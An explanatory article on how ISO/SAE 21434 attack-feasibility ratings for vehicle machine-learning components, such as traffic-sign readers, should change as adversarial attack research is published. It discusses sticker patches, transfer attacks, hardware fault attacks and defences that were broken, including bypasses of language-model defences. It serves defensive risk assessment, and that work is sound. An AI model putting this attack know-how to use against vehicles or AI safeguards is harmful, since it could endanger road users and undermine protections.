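# Re-rating attack feasibility for machine learning components in vehicles as attack research advances

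## What does an attack feasibility rating measure, and why can it go out of date?

An attack feasibility rating is a judgement, on a four-level scale, of how easily someone could carry out a particular attack on a road vehicle. Manufacturers and their suppliers assign these ratings while designing a vehicle, and combine each one with a rating of the harm the attack could do. They use the resulting risk value to help decide whether to build in protection. The method comes from ISO/SAE 21434, *Road vehicles* (2021), a joint standard of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and SAE International, an association of engineers. United Nations Regulation No. 155 requires a risk assessment of the vehicle for type approval, the official permission to put a model on the market.

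Part of each rating depends on what attackers know how to do. For components that use machine learning, such as the camera software that recognises signs and lanes, much of that knowledge comes from published research. The vehicle may stay on the road for well over a decade after its engineers set the rating.

### An altered traffic sign

Many cars have a camera system that reads traffic signs, and strips of paper on a sign can be enough to make such software misread it. *Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) reports a test in which two printed horizontal bars, covering about 19% of the sign's surface, were fixed to a real Speed Limit 35 sign. Four image-recognition networks were each given photographs of the sign from four distances between 76 and 458 centimetres, and they read it correctly in 6 of 16 cases. When trained with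 the method the paper proposes, the same four designs read it correctly in 12 of 16. The photographs were taken close up, and a car at 35 miles an hour covers the longest of the distances in about three-tenths of a second. The test is therefore evidence about the networks, and much weaker evidence about a camera approaching the sign in traffic.

The sign reader is a machine learning component, a vehicle part whose behaviour comes from training on example data instead of rules written by a programmer. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered to make a machine learning model give a wrong output. The alteration may exist only in an image file's pixels. If someone prints or wears it so that a camera picks it up from the scene, it is a physical adversarial example. The paper bars are adversarial patches, a common type that *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic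 Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (2026) describes as small printed stickers on or near an object.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) maintains a taxonomy of the wider field of adversarial machine learning, which sorts attacks partly by what the attacker knows and can do. In what NIST calls an evasion attack, the attacker alters an input to change a system's response. SecurityWeek's report on an earlier edition of the taxonomy gives confusing lane markings as an example.

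The attacker's knowledge matters a good deal here, because outsiders normally cannot look inside a manufacturer's sign reader. They can instead build the attack on a model they do have and hope that it also works on the one in the car, which is called a transfer attack. The paper bars were a transfer attack, since the experimenters had computed them using different models from the ones that later read the sign.

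Transfer attacks have worked on commercial cars, but not reliably. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported the first successful physical attack on a commercial classification system, using altered signs that consistently fooled a car's sign recognition in real driving conditions. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024) tested commercial systems against every earlier attack that had shown this kind of physical transfer, focusing on attacks that make a system miss a sign entirely. It did not find that the attacks worked generally across vehicle models and sign types.

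A laboratory result does not establish how exposed a particular car is. ISO defines a weakness as a defect or characteristic that can lead to undesirable behaviour, and a vulnerability as a weakness that someone can exploit as part of an attack. A network's susceptibility to stickers is a weakness. The manufacturer has to do a risk assessment to find out whether it is also a vulnerability in a particular car and, if so, how serious it is.

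### From asset to treatment decision

ISO/SAE 21434 calls this procedure threat analysis and risk assessment (TARA). *Integrating of Attack Patterns and Threat Modeling to Support Security Analysis* (Marques, Villela and colleagues, 2026) sets out in full the standard's own example, a headlamp system that dips its beam when a camera detects an approaching car. The analysts first identify an asset, meaning something of value, and the property of it that needs protecting. In this example, they need to protect the integrity of the message that switches the lamp on. They then describe a damage scenario, in which the lamp goes out while the car is travelling at medium speed at night and the car hits a tree. They rate the impact on safety, money, operation and privacy as negligible, moderate, major or severe, and they rate this collision as severe. They also name a threat scenario that could cause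 the damage, such as someone forging the message.

The analysts then lay out the attack paths, each a sequence of deliberate actions that brings the threat scenario about. In the headlamp example, an attacker breaks into the navigation unit over Bluetooth and makes it send malicious signals, which the gateway forwards, and a forged message then turns the lamp off. The analysts rate the attack feasibility of each path as very low, low, medium or high, and they rate this one medium. They combine feasibility with impact to get a risk value from 1 to 5, which is 4 in this example. Finally, the manufacturer decides how to treat the risk. It can avoid the risk by removing its source, reduce it with security controls, share it through a contract or insurance, or retain it. If it shares the risk, or retains it based on assumptions, it records its reasons as a cybersecurity claim.

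For the sign reader, the asset would be the speed limit it reports, and the damage scenario might be a crash at a speed too high for the road. One attack path is to compute a patch using a similar model, print it and stick it on a sign. Another might be to forge the reported limit directly through the car's internal network. When several paths lead to the same threat scenario, the standard gives the example of taking the highest feasibility rating among them, so a single easy path sets the rating for the whole scenario.

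ISO defines attack feasibility as the "ease of successfully carrying out the corresponding set of actions". Its four levels describe how much effort an attack path takes. According to the standard, as quoted in Grimm's (2026) doctoral thesis, *A cybersecurity operations approach for vehicles based on holistic monitoring*, "very low" means that the path takes very high effort and "high" means that it takes low effort. The rating does not measure how many people would want to carry out an attack, such as putting stickers on road signs.

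Analysts sometimes include likelihood in a feasibility rating. Marques and colleagues used a public catalogue of attack patterns to calculate feasibility, adding a score for the skill an attack requires to a score for how likely it is to occur. In their analysis, the forged headlamp message had a risk value of 3 instead of 4. They attribute the difference to their feasibility calculation and suggest that the lower value may be more realistic. But the catalogue also rates the attack's severity one level below the maximum, and on their matrix that alone is enough to lower the risk value from 4 to 3.

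### The points behind a rating

The standard leaves the rating method open and offers three examples in its Annex G. The most detailed is the attack-potential approach, in which the analyst awards points for five things an attack requires and adds them up. A higher sum means a harder attack and so a lower feasibility rating. Breier and Hou (2026), in *Automotive Hardware Attacks*, list the example values:

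| Factor | Levels and points |
|---|---|
| Elapsed time | up to 1 day: 0; up to 1 week: 1; up to 1 month: 4; up to 6 months: 17; more than 6 months: 19 |
| Specialist expertise | layman: 0; proficient: 3; expert: 6; multiple experts: 8 |
| Knowledge of the item | public: 0; restricted: 3; confidential: 7; strictly confidential: 11 |
| Window of opportunity | unlimited: 0; easy: 1; moderate: 4; difficult: 10 |
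| Equipment | standard: 0; specialized: 4; bespoke: 7; multiple bespoke: 9 |

| Attack potential score | Attack feasibility rating |
|---|---|
| 0 to 13 | High |
| 14 to 19 | Medium |
| 20 to 24 | Low |
| 25 and above | Very low |

Elapsed time includes the time needed to find a vulnerability, develop a way to exploit it and apply it. Knowledge of the item reflects how closely the manufacturer guards the information the attacker needs. The window of opportunity describes the attacker's access to the car. It is unlimited for the car's owner and difficult for a stranger who must remove a part and put it back unnoticed.

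The points rise unevenly. Going from "up to 1 month" to "up to 6 months" adds 13 points, which is by far the largest step in the table and more than the combined width of the medium and low bands.

Suppose a team rates the printed patch against its own sign reader. The team judges that an expert (6) would need up to six months (17) to produce a patch that works on this system, using public information (0) and standard equipment (0), with easy access to a roadside sign (1). The scores add up to 24, which gives a rating of low. These numbers are invented for illustration.

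The scale derives from ISO/IEC 18045, a manual for people who evaluate the security of IT products. A fourth edition, ISO's *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2026), replaced the 2022 edition in May 2026. Its foreword lists the main changes as alignment with a companion series of standards and reviews of the terminology and the evaluators' work units. The list does not include a new attack-potential scale. Annex G of ISO/SAE 21434 prints its own example values, which stay the same until that standard is itself revised.

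### From rating to risk value

To turn feasibility and impact into a risk value, a manufacturer can use a matrix. The standard gives this example in its Annex H, as Marques and colleagues reproduce it:

| Impact | Very low feasibility | Low feasibility | Medium feasibility | High feasibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Major | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Moderate | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Negligible | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

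With a low feasibility rating, the sticker attack has a risk value of 3 if the team considers the possible crash severe, or 2 if the team considers it major. Each step up in feasibility adds one point in either case.

For threat scenarios with a risk value of 1, ISO permits the manufacturer to omit its requirements for a cybersecurity concept, secure product development and validation. The manufacturer must still treat any remaining risk, but may do so with less rigour. Any attack with a very low feasibility rating and less than severe impact has a risk value of 1. If the team has overestimated the difficulty of such an attack, the vehicle may go into production without anyone having designed or tested a defence against it.

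These values are examples, and companies and researchers use others. Grimm works mainly with HEAVENS 2.0, a published TARA method that gives 0 to 3 points for each of four factors, which do not include elapsed time. Here more points mean an easier attack. If the invented sticker attack gets 1 point for an expert attacker, 3 for public knowledge, 2 for a large window of opportunity and 3 for standard equipment, it scores 9 out of 12, or 0.75, which is in the medium band. In HEAVENS 2.0's own matrix, medium feasibility and severe impact give a risk value of 5. The same attack gets a 3 under the standard's example values, so readers need to know which method produced a risk value to interpret it.

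*SoK* (2024), a survey of attacks on the cameras of autonomous vehicles, took a partly similar approach. It used the standard's attack-potential method but dropped elapsed time, on the grounds that most of the attacks exploit hardware characteristics and the factor loses its proper meaning in such cases. It replaced the window of opportunity with the distance at which the original experimenters had tested each attack.

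The approach has also drawn deeper criticism, some of which Breier and Hou collect. Greiner and colleagues, writing from within the industry, reported that it gives inconsistent results that often do not reflect reality, and that analysts understand the window of opportunity in very different ways. Schröder and Breier measured the effort of attacking machine learning models in automated driving with several indicators and concluded that a single value cannot express it. The procedure still needs one value per attack path to fill in a matrix, but their conclusion is a reason to keep the five separate judgements on file along with the sum.

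Annex G also includes two other rating methods. One is based on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), a general scheme for grading security flaws. The other is based only on the attack vector, meaning whether the attacker works over a network, from an adjacent network, locally or with physical access. Neither method has a term for time or expertise, so new research hardly changes the ratings.

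### The unstated date

In the attack-potential approach, new research affects the rating through two of the five factors, elapsed time and expertise. Breier and Hou write that analysts rate both according to what experts know at the time of the rating. They are discussing physical attacks on vehicle electronics, but a team that rates a sticker attack with Annex G uses the same two factors. The other three depend more on the product and on the attacker's access to it. Once someone publishes a working method, the time and expertise an attack requires can both fall, even if the car's software stays the same.

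A rating that gives credit for a defence can go out of date in the same way. According to *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training*, attackers who adapt to a defence routinely break those whose robustness has been shown only by experiments. If a team has added months to the elapsed time because its sign reader includes such a defence, the extra months are justified only until someone finds a way around it.

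The standard allows for such changes. In its provisions on reusing an existing component, ISO warns that known attacks may have changed since the original development, for example because attack techniques have evolved. It also requires the manufacturer to keep the documents in its cybersecurity plan accurate until the design is released for production; separate duties apply after a sale. But a rating of "low" or "medium" does not include a date, so someone reading it five years later cannot tell from the rating alone which attacks the analysts knew about.

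In the invented example, elapsed time and expertise account for 23 of the 24 points. If the team did its work in March 2026, it established only that the attack was hard at that time.

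## How does a published attack change the score?

In the invented example, the sticker attack scored 24 points and had a low feasibility rating. Suppose a research group now publishes a method for making stickers that fool this kind of sign reader. The car hasn't changed, but the team had estimated that the attack would take an expert up to six months on the assumption that the expert had to work out the method alone.

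The automotive scale is based on ISO/IEC 18045, which is also the evaluation manual of the Common Criteria, an international certification scheme. According to the Common Criteria (2022) manual, freely available information and attack tools can make an attacker substantially more capable. When evaluators assess a product built from certified parts, they can disregard vulnerabilities that were already public, unless the effort needed to exploit one has since fallen significantly. How far the effort falls after a publication depends on which of the five factors the new result affects.

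### Which results lower which factor

A written method mainly lowers elapsed time, because someone who has read the paper can skip much of the development work.

The reader may still need an expert's skills, however. The Joint Interpretation Library's *Application of Attack Potential to Smartcards and Similar Devices* (2024), guidance for European certifiers, distinguishes experts, who can implement a new attack from a paper or adapt a complex attack to a particular target, from proficient attackers, who can follow a procedure that someone else has developed and change settings only where the instructions explain how. By these definitions, a paper alone leaves expertise at 6 points on the automotive scale, while released code with good instructions can lower it to 3.

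Free attack software has existed for years. *An Analysis of Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Autonomous Driving Models* (2020) named CleverHans and Foolbox as two common open-source toolkits. But the study left out the three top-ranked driving models on a public leaderboard because existing attacks did not apply to the structure they used to process video. Attacking them would have needed an expert, even with the toolkits.

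The score for knowledge of the item falls when an attack works without inside knowledge. A team that assumed the attacker needs confidential details of the sign reader's network would have given 7 points, and a successful transfer attack, such as the one in *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs*, reduces that to 0. In *Model-Free Stealthy Attack on Vehicle Systems and Its Implications for ISO/SAE 21434*, ud din and Ahmed (2026) calculated that when an attack on lane keeping no longer needed inside knowledge, its score fell by 13 points (7 for knowledge, 3 for expertise and 3 for elapsed time) and its feasibility rating rose from low to high.

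The window of opportunity is harder to connect to research results. *Security Risk Analysis Methodologies for Automotive Systems* (2023) defines it as the type of access an attacker needs, physical or logical, and the time the attacker has. A sticker that works only from a few metres away in good light gives an attacker few chances. If researchers make it work from farther away, or in rain and darkness, the attacker has more chances, and a team could reasonably lower the factor, though the definition does not mention weather or distance. Breier and Hou also cite Kamtam and colleagues, who found that the factor does not separate remote attacks from physical ones and proposed estimating it by simulation. In the sticker example, lowering the factor can take at most 1 point off the total, because access to a roadside sign scores only 1 point.

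The equipment rating falls when printed paper or consumer electronics can replace laboratory apparatus. ENISA's *Application of attack potential to smartcards and similar devices* (2025), a draft from the EU's cybersecurity agency, sorts tools mainly by purchase price. Standard equipment costs up to €10,000, specialized equipment costs up to €200,000, and anything above that is bespoke. The draft lists a high-end graphics card as standard, so by its criteria an attacker could compute and print an adversarial patch with standard equipment. It also warns that the categories will need revision as computing power grows and tools get cheaper, so the equipment rating can fall even if no one publishes a new attack.

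Many advances do not affect any of the five factors. *Off the Rails* (2026) presents a digital attack on planners, the software that chooses a car's path. The attack succeeded 100% of the time against all four planners tested, compared with 85% to 100% for an earlier attack that could change the image by the same amount. It also degraded the driving much more. But both attacks require much the same access, skills and tools. Reliability can still matter indirectly, because an attack that needs fewer attempts takes less time. Worse driving might also be a reason to revisit the impact rating.

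### The first attacker and the follower

Breier and Hou estimated how much publication changes the score for four attacks on vehicle electronics. The first attacker has to study how the chip behaves, which can take weeks or months. A later attacker has the published procedure and the same equipment.

| Hardware attack | First attacker | Follower |
|---|---|---|
| Reading memory through an open debug interface, a connection meant for engineers | 4 (high) | 3 (high) |
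| Voltage glitch, a brief disturbance of the power supply that defeats an access check | 14 (medium) | 8 (high) |
| Power analysis, which works out a secret key from the chip's power consumption | 14 (medium) | 8 (high) |
| Electromagnetic fault, a pulse that defeats the check on start-up or update software | 27 (very low) | 11 (high) |

These sums assume that the attacker owns the vehicle or has bought a spare unit, needs no confidential information and faces no specific countermeasures. For a stranger with difficult access to the car, every sum is 10 points higher. The follower's electromagnetic attack then scores 21, which is a low feasibility rating.

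Publication makes almost no difference to the first attack, which was already easy. The voltage glitch and the power analysis each lose 3 points for time and 3 for expertise. The electromagnetic attack loses 16 points, all for time, because the estimate falls from up to six months to up to a week. If the impact is severe, this attack's risk value rises from 2 to 5 on the standard's example matrix. Breier and Hou still rate the attack as requiring an expert, presumably because anyone repeating it has to search for the right position and timing of the pulse on each new target.

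Breier and Hou derived these values from published attacks, without measuring how long later attackers took to repeat them, and they accept that other analysts might choose different levels. For example, they count a voltage glitcher as specialized equipment, which adds 4 points, although the cheapest cost only tens of dollars. ENISA lists a workstation for electrical glitches as standard equipment. Under ENISA's classification, the first attacker's sum would be 10 instead of 14, and the attack would have a high feasibility rating even before it was published.

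### The step between one month and six

Most of the fall in the electromagnetic attack's score comes from the scale's 13-point step between "up to one month" (4 points) and "up to six months" (17 points). Because 17 points is above the range for a high feasibility rating, an attack that takes more than a month cannot be rated high, even if a layman could carry it out with public information, a laptop and unlimited access.

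When a publication reduces the time needed for an attack to a month, its score drops by 13 points at once. An attack that scored 25 or 26 goes from very low to high feasibility, a change of three levels. An attack that scored between 20 and 24 goes from low to high. The sticker attack's score, for example, falls from 24 to 11, and its risk value rises from 3 to 5 if the impact is severe.

Elsewhere on the scale, large reductions in time have little or no effect. Cutting the work from six months to five weeks doesn't change the score, because both durations belong to the same level. Cutting it from a month to a week lowers the score by only 3 points. An attack that starts at 40 points because it needs confidential information and rare equipment can lose 13 points and still have a very low feasibility rating.

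The size of a research advance is thus a poor guide to how much a rating will change. If the team's original estimate was five weeks, a modest improvement in the method could change the score by 13 points. The team can check this only if it recorded the estimate itself, not just the range, since "up to six months" could mean five weeks or twenty-five.

### Adapting an attack to an unknown model

Breier and Hou give figures for hardware attacks and say that sensor spoofing (deceiving a sensor with false input) needs its own interpretation of feasibility. A sticker that fools a camera is close to spoofing, so a team assessing a sign reader should not copy their figures.

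Some of Breier and Hou's reasoning about attacks on electronics also applies to machine learning components. Once one group has invented a method for making patches, later attackers can build on it. An attacker can also buy a second-hand camera unit and test stickers on it without a time limit, as Breier and Hou's attackers do with spare electronics. If every car of that type runs the same software, a sticker that fools the spare unit has a good chance of fooling the others. A shared perception model is similar in that respect to a secret key that a manufacturer has put in every vehicle.

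Attackers usually know less about a car's machine learning model than about a chip, and this is the important difference when they try to repeat a published attack. They can often buy the same chip, but they usually do not know which model the car uses, how the manufacturer trained it or what the rest of the software does with its output. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* found that published attacks could succeed every time against certain functions of commercial systems, but that overall success was much lower than expected. It identifies one potential major cause, which is that today's commercial systems commonly memorize the signs they have detected. If a system remembers a sign after reading it once, a sticker meant to hide the sign has to work during the car's whole approach.

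A sticker that fools the model may not affect the car. *A Taxonomy of System-Level Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) counts a system-level attack as successful only if the model's error influences later components and eventually makes the system fail. An attack path in a TARA has to reach the damage scenario, so a paper that measures only the model's errors covers just the first part of the path.

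The follower's score therefore depends on how long it takes to adapt the attack. Adapting a complex attack to a particular target is expert work under the Joint Interpretation Library's definitions, so the sticker attack keeps its 6 points for expertise. If an expert can adapt it within a month, the score is 11 and the rating is high. If adaptation takes between one and six months, the score stays at 24 and the rating stays low. If the released code works on the car almost unchanged, a proficient attacker might need only a week, and the score would be 5.

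A paper's success rate on other systems does not show which of these estimates is right. Breier and Hou make a similar allowance for hardware by not rating an attacker as a follower if evidence shows that the attacker must study each unit afresh. A sign reader falls in between, since the attacker may have to adapt the attack once for each software version, but not for each car.

### How smart-card certifiers divide the effort

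Certifiers of smart cards, such as bank cards, met this problem earlier. The Joint Interpretation Library tells evaluators to score every attack in two phases. Identification is the effort of creating the attack and showing that it works on the product. Exploitation is the effort of repeating it on another copy of the product, with a step-by-step script from the first phase. The guidance explains that users of certificates need to know what an attack costs "once a script is published on the Internet". The points for elapsed time are as follows:

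| Elapsed time | Identification | Exploitation |
|---|---|---|
| Less than an hour | 0 | 0 |
| Less than a day | 1 | 3 |
| Less than a week | 2 | 4 |
| Less than a month | 3 | 6 |
| More than a month | 5 | 8 |

The evaluator adds the points for inventing an attack to the points for repeating it, so the first attacker's work still counts. But time spent repeating an attack scores more points than the same time spent inventing it, and publication does not affect the work that every follower must repeat.

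The scale also lacks the big step in ISO/SAE 21434's example, as no step in the table is larger than 3 points. GlobalPlatform's *Attack Experts WG for CSVF* (2026), a presentation from an industry standards body, gives the bands that evaluators use for the total. A product with 16 to 20 points resists attackers with basic potential, one with 21 to 24 resists those with enhanced-basic potential, and one with 25 to 30 resists those with moderate potential. Each band is wider than the largest step for time, so a change of one level in elapsed time cannot move a product across a whole band.

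The relevant certification body also sets a date after which it considers a new type of attack mature, and a shared working group harmonises these decisions. After that date, evaluators award no points for the time or expertise that went into developing the attack.

ISO/SAE 21434 does not score developing an attack separately from repeating it. Two analysts can both use the example scale correctly, yet one gives the electromagnetic attack 27 points for the first attacker and the other gives it 11 for a follower. The total does not show which attacker the analyst meant or how far the score would drop if someone published the method. The standard also has no procedure for declaring an attack mature, so each manufacturer has to decide when to stop counting the development time. A team could score the two phases separately for its own records, which would give it an estimate for the follower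 before any paper appeared.

The two-phase method assumes that the first attacker passes everything on to later attackers. The guidance calls this a worst case and notes that rival criminal organizations might not share an attack that earns them money. The assumption is more realistic for research on perception models, because academics publish their methods so that others can use them. But if a paper leaves out the code or settings that made the attack work, the assumption still overstates what later attackers know.

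### Whether one number can express the effort

All of these calculations assume that an analyst can add up time, skill and equipment. In *RMF*, Schröder and Breier (2024) used an experiment to illustrate their objection to a single value.

Researchers trained a small network on photographs of German road signs and then poisoned it, meaning they tampered with its training data. Altering half of the training images cut the network's accuracy from 94% to 6%. They recorded the attacker's effort as 21 steps, 1,037 seconds of running time, and hardware use of 9% of the processor and about 8 gigabytes of graphics memory. Steps, seconds and hardware use have no common unit, so the researchers kept the three measures of effort separate, alongside a fourth for the damage.

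Unlike someone who puts a sticker on a road sign, the attacker in this experiment needs access to the training data. The running time also leaves out most of what elapsed time covers on the automotive scale. Schröder and Breier used a public toolkit that already contained the attack, so the 17 minutes include only the computing time of someone reusing the attack and exclude the work of inventing the method.

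Their objection still applies to the attack-potential score. Annex G can add months to skills only because it assigns points to both by convention. Schröder and Breier's measurements do not justify adding 13 points for going from one month to six and 6 points for going from a layman to an expert. The total is therefore not a measurement of effort, though it may be good enough for sorting attacks into four bands if everyone uses the same convention.

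The total can also hide how vulnerable a rating is to new research, so a team needs the five separate values to predict the effect of a published attack. Suppose two invented attack paths both score 21, which gives them a low feasibility rating. The first needs a proficient attacker (3), up to six months (17) and easy access (1). The second takes a week (1), but needs a proficient attacker (3), restricted information (3), specialized equipment (4) and difficult access to the car (10). If someone publishes a method that reduces the development time to a week, the first path falls to 5 points and its rating rises to high, while the second stays at 21.

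Schröder and Breier expect that analysts will be able to compare attacks better once researchers have measured more of them in this way. When they wrote, they had no comparable data on the effort other attacks require.

### When a rating can fall

A published attack method stays public, so the passage of time alone is not a reason to lower the attack's feasibility rating. A team can lower the rating if the product has changed or if new evidence shows that the attack is harder than the team thought.

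If the team replaces the model, an adversarial patch computed for the old sign reader may not work on the new one. But the patch may still transfer, or an attacker may be able to rerun the published method on the new model. The team should therefore test the known attacks on the new model, and estimate the effort of adapting them, before it adds any points to the score.

A new defence also needs testing before it can raise an attack's score. In Breier and Hou's method, a team can claim that a product resists an attack only with evidence that covers the configuration in use. Their worked example includes a power-analysis attack on the security module that holds a car's communication keys. The attack scores 27, a very low feasibility rating, if the supplier provides a suitable evaluation summary, and 8, a high rating, if not. A description of the countermeasure does not count as evidence. Breier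 and Hou mention a parity check that proved ineffective against laser faults, and a defence that shuffled the order of operations but leaked information while generating the shuffle. For a sign reader, the equivalent evidence would be a test in which the attackers know about the defence and try to get around it, since a test with old patches would show only that those patches no longer work.

A rating can also fall because a published attack fails to replicate. Suppose the team raised the sticker attack to high after reading the paper, then found that the published patch had no effect on its own camera. An attacker could not simply copy the patch, but the team would still need to establish that adapting the method would take more than a month before restoring the 13 points. If experts worked on the adaptation for a month and failed, the team would have much better grounds for returning to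 a low rating. Another manufacturer's negative result would be weaker evidence, because some attacks that did poorly across commercial systems overall still worked every time against particular functions.

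## How quickly have attacks on machine learning become easier?

In the sticker example, the rating becomes wrong because a published method saves the attacker months of work. The evidence on how often this happens is mixed. Researchers have broken several prominent defences for image recognition within months of their publication. Attacks on driving systems have sometimes taken years to move from the laboratory to a car on sale, and most of the attacks tried on recent production cars failed. AI agents can now do part of an attack researcher's job and are improving fast, but their main tests have involved image files and language models, not vehicles.

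### How long defences have lasted

*AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) describes three common kinds of defence against adversarial examples. A developer can train the model on adversarial examples until it classifies them correctly, add a detector that rejects suspicious images, or clean each image before it reaches the model. The usual measure of success is robust accuracy, the share of test images that the model still classifies correctly under attack. This share depends on how strong the attack is. The most demanding test is an adaptive attack, which is designed against one particular defence using knowledge of how it works.

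In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences from that year's International Conference on Learning Representations that claimed to withstand an attacker with full access to the model. Such an attacker normally follows the model's gradient, which shows how each small change to the image would change the output. Seven of the defences made the gradient useless without removing the adversarial examples. By approximating the gradient, the researchers defeated six of the seven completely and one partly. The other two defences used forms of adversarial training. The standard version kept 47% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10, a widely used set of small photographs.

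Researchers then improved their tests of defences. Almost no defence papers included an adaptive attack in 2017, about a third did in 2018, and nearly all did by 2020. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) selected 13 defences from leading conferences to find out whether the better tests had produced better defences. They circumvented all 13 and reported every defence they had selected, so the result is not due to omitting defences that held. Unlike in 2018, they needed no new techniques.

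Dates are available for a few cases. One of the 13 was ME-Net, which cleans images before classifying them. Carlini (2024), in *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses*, counts two months from ME-Net's publication in December 2019 to when it was broken in February 2020. But ME-Net had already appeared at a conference in mid-2019, so eight months is closer.

A later defence called SABRE passed review at IEEE S&P 2024, one of the top computer security conferences. Carlini changed one line of the developers' own test code, and SABRE's robust accuracy fell to 0%. The developers revised the defence three times and Carlini broke each revision, the third on 27 May 2024, the same day they finished releasing it.

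A defence called Ensemble Everything Everywhere came out in August 2024. The first report of a break followed three months later, in November, but a bug had made the changes to the images ten times larger than the rules allowed, so a valid break took longer. The corrected version, *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2024), reports an attack that reduced robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 62% to 11%. Zhang and colleagues used only existing techniques, and they write that breaking a defence is now mainly a matter of applying known techniques rigorously.

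SABRE never had the robustness its paper reported, so its interval is only the time it took for someone to notice, not the time attackers needed to catch up. If a vehicle team had added months to its estimate because its sign reader used such a defence, the estimate would have been wrong from the start. Much the same is true of the other breaks since 2020, because the necessary techniques already existed when the defences came out.

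The pattern has continued. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini, Sitawarin and co-workers, 2025) describes attacks that bypassed 12 recent defences for language models, with success rates above 90% for most of them. Attack success rates for most of these defences were originally reported as near zero. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) tested ways of cleaning images that need little computation, for AI agents that shop on the web, where a seller might alter a product picture. With ordinary image compression, the agents' robust accuracy was 40% if the attacker did not know about the compression and 8% if the attacker did. With added random noise, the figures were 40% and 12%. These tests used only 60 cases, but the drops are large.

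Some defences also look strong because they are hard to test. Purification defences run an image through a generative model in many partly random steps, and computing the exact gradient through all those steps takes a great deal of memory. *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations* (2026) describes a way to compute it with less memory. Until evaluators use such a method, a purification defence may score well in part because their hardware cannot compute the exact gradient.

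*Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) describes a persistent cycle in which defences are proposed and then broken. Adversarial training and certified defences have held up better. Adversarial training remains robust in experiments, but it scales poorly to large models, and its protection does not extend to kinds of attack that were absent from the training. Certified defences come with a mathematical guarantee, but the common type that the paper discusses requires substantial computation, and its guarantee typically covers only the smallest of the changes that a person would fail to notice.

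None of these works establishes how long a typical defence lasts. Carlini, Rando and colleagues count more than thirty published defences that later analysis showed to be ineffective, but their search of ten years of papers found 1,652 that might describe a defence. They also explain that researchers get little credit for breaking just one defence, so published attacks tend to cover eight or ten at a time. A defence without a published break may therefore never have been seriously examined. The known lifetimes come from defences that attracted a specialist's attention, so they are probably shorter than average.

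Most of the image-defence tests gave the attacker the complete model, which an outsider testing stickers in a car park does not have. A team can use this history to judge whether a defence deserves any points, but not to estimate how long an outsider would need to fool a particular sign reader.

### Slow gains on the leaderboard

Individual defences have failed within months, but general progress on robustness has taken years. RobustBench is a public leaderboard that tests defended models with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attack methods. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) analysed all 186 adversarially trained models in the RobustBench catalogue, which date from 2018 to 2024. CodeSOTA's *Adversarial Robustness* page, which collects benchmark results, gives scores for some of the models from between those years.

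| Model | Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training, 2018 | 47% | Athalye and colleagues |
| A 2021 model | 66.1% | CodeSOTA |
| A 2023 model | 71.1% | CodeSOTA |
| Most robust model in the catalogue to 2024 | 75.3% | Bunzel |

The 2018 figure comes from a different attack, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests a gain of four to five percentage points a year. The best model still gets about a quarter of these small photographs wrong when an attacker can change each pixel by up to 8 steps out of 255. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, call this kind of task a "toy" problem and point out that progress has been slow even on it.

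Making a model robust also lowers its accuracy when nobody is attacking it. The best model in the table is then right 93.6% of the time, while the best ordinary model reaches 99.5%. Across the 98 models that Bunzel compared on this test, the average gap is 12 points. On ImageNet, a set of larger and more varied photographs, it is almost 18. A manufacturer would accept a higher risk of misreading untouched signs on every drive to protect against an attack that may never come. That helps to explain why a team might prefer a defence that reduces accuracy less, even if it has a worse record against attacks.

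Leaderboard scores are best read as upper limits on robustness. Ensemble Everything Everywhere also scored 62% against AutoAttack before Zhang and colleagues designed an attack specifically for it. They make an exception for adversarial training, the kind of defence Bunzel analysed, because they consider it the only kind of experimental defence that has not been broken. The leaderboard also measures resistance to faint changes across a whole image, not to a conspicuous sticker on part of a sign.

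In 2018, an attacker with full access to an undefended image classifier could already fool it almost at will, and that has not changed much. However, how well a particular defence is thought to work can change within months. A rating that depends on an unproven defence is therefore more likely to need revision after new research than one that assumes the model can be fooled and gets its points from other obstacles, such as the attacker's lack of access.

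### From the laboratory to cars on sale

*Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, presented at the NDSS security conference in February 2025, provides the best evidence for attacks on real signs. It lists six earlier works, from 2017 to 2024, that used stickers or posters to hide real signs from a model or make it see signs that were not there. Four of the six showed that the attack transferred to another model. Only two tried the attack on a commercial car, and each of those used a single vehicle model.

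The list covers only hiding and appearing attacks, which is presumably why it leaves out *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs*. That paper reported success on a commercial system in July 2019, so it took only about a year after the well-known stop-sign stickers of 2018 for someone to get such an attack, broadly defined, to work on a product.

The answer looks quite different for particular attacks. The NDSS researchers took the three hiding attacks that had transferred in the physical world, built each one with two models, and tried them on four cars from the 2023 and 2024 model years. Two of the cars could read stop signs and three could read 25 mph speed limit signs (one could read both). The researchers ran each of the 30 combinations of attack, model, car and sign three times.

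| Attack | Transfer success in the original paper | Combinations that succeeded on production cars |
|---|---|---|
| RP2 (2018) | 18.9% | 1 of 10 |
| SIB (2019) | 46.1% | 1 of 10 |
| FTE (2022) | 89.8% | 0 of 10 |

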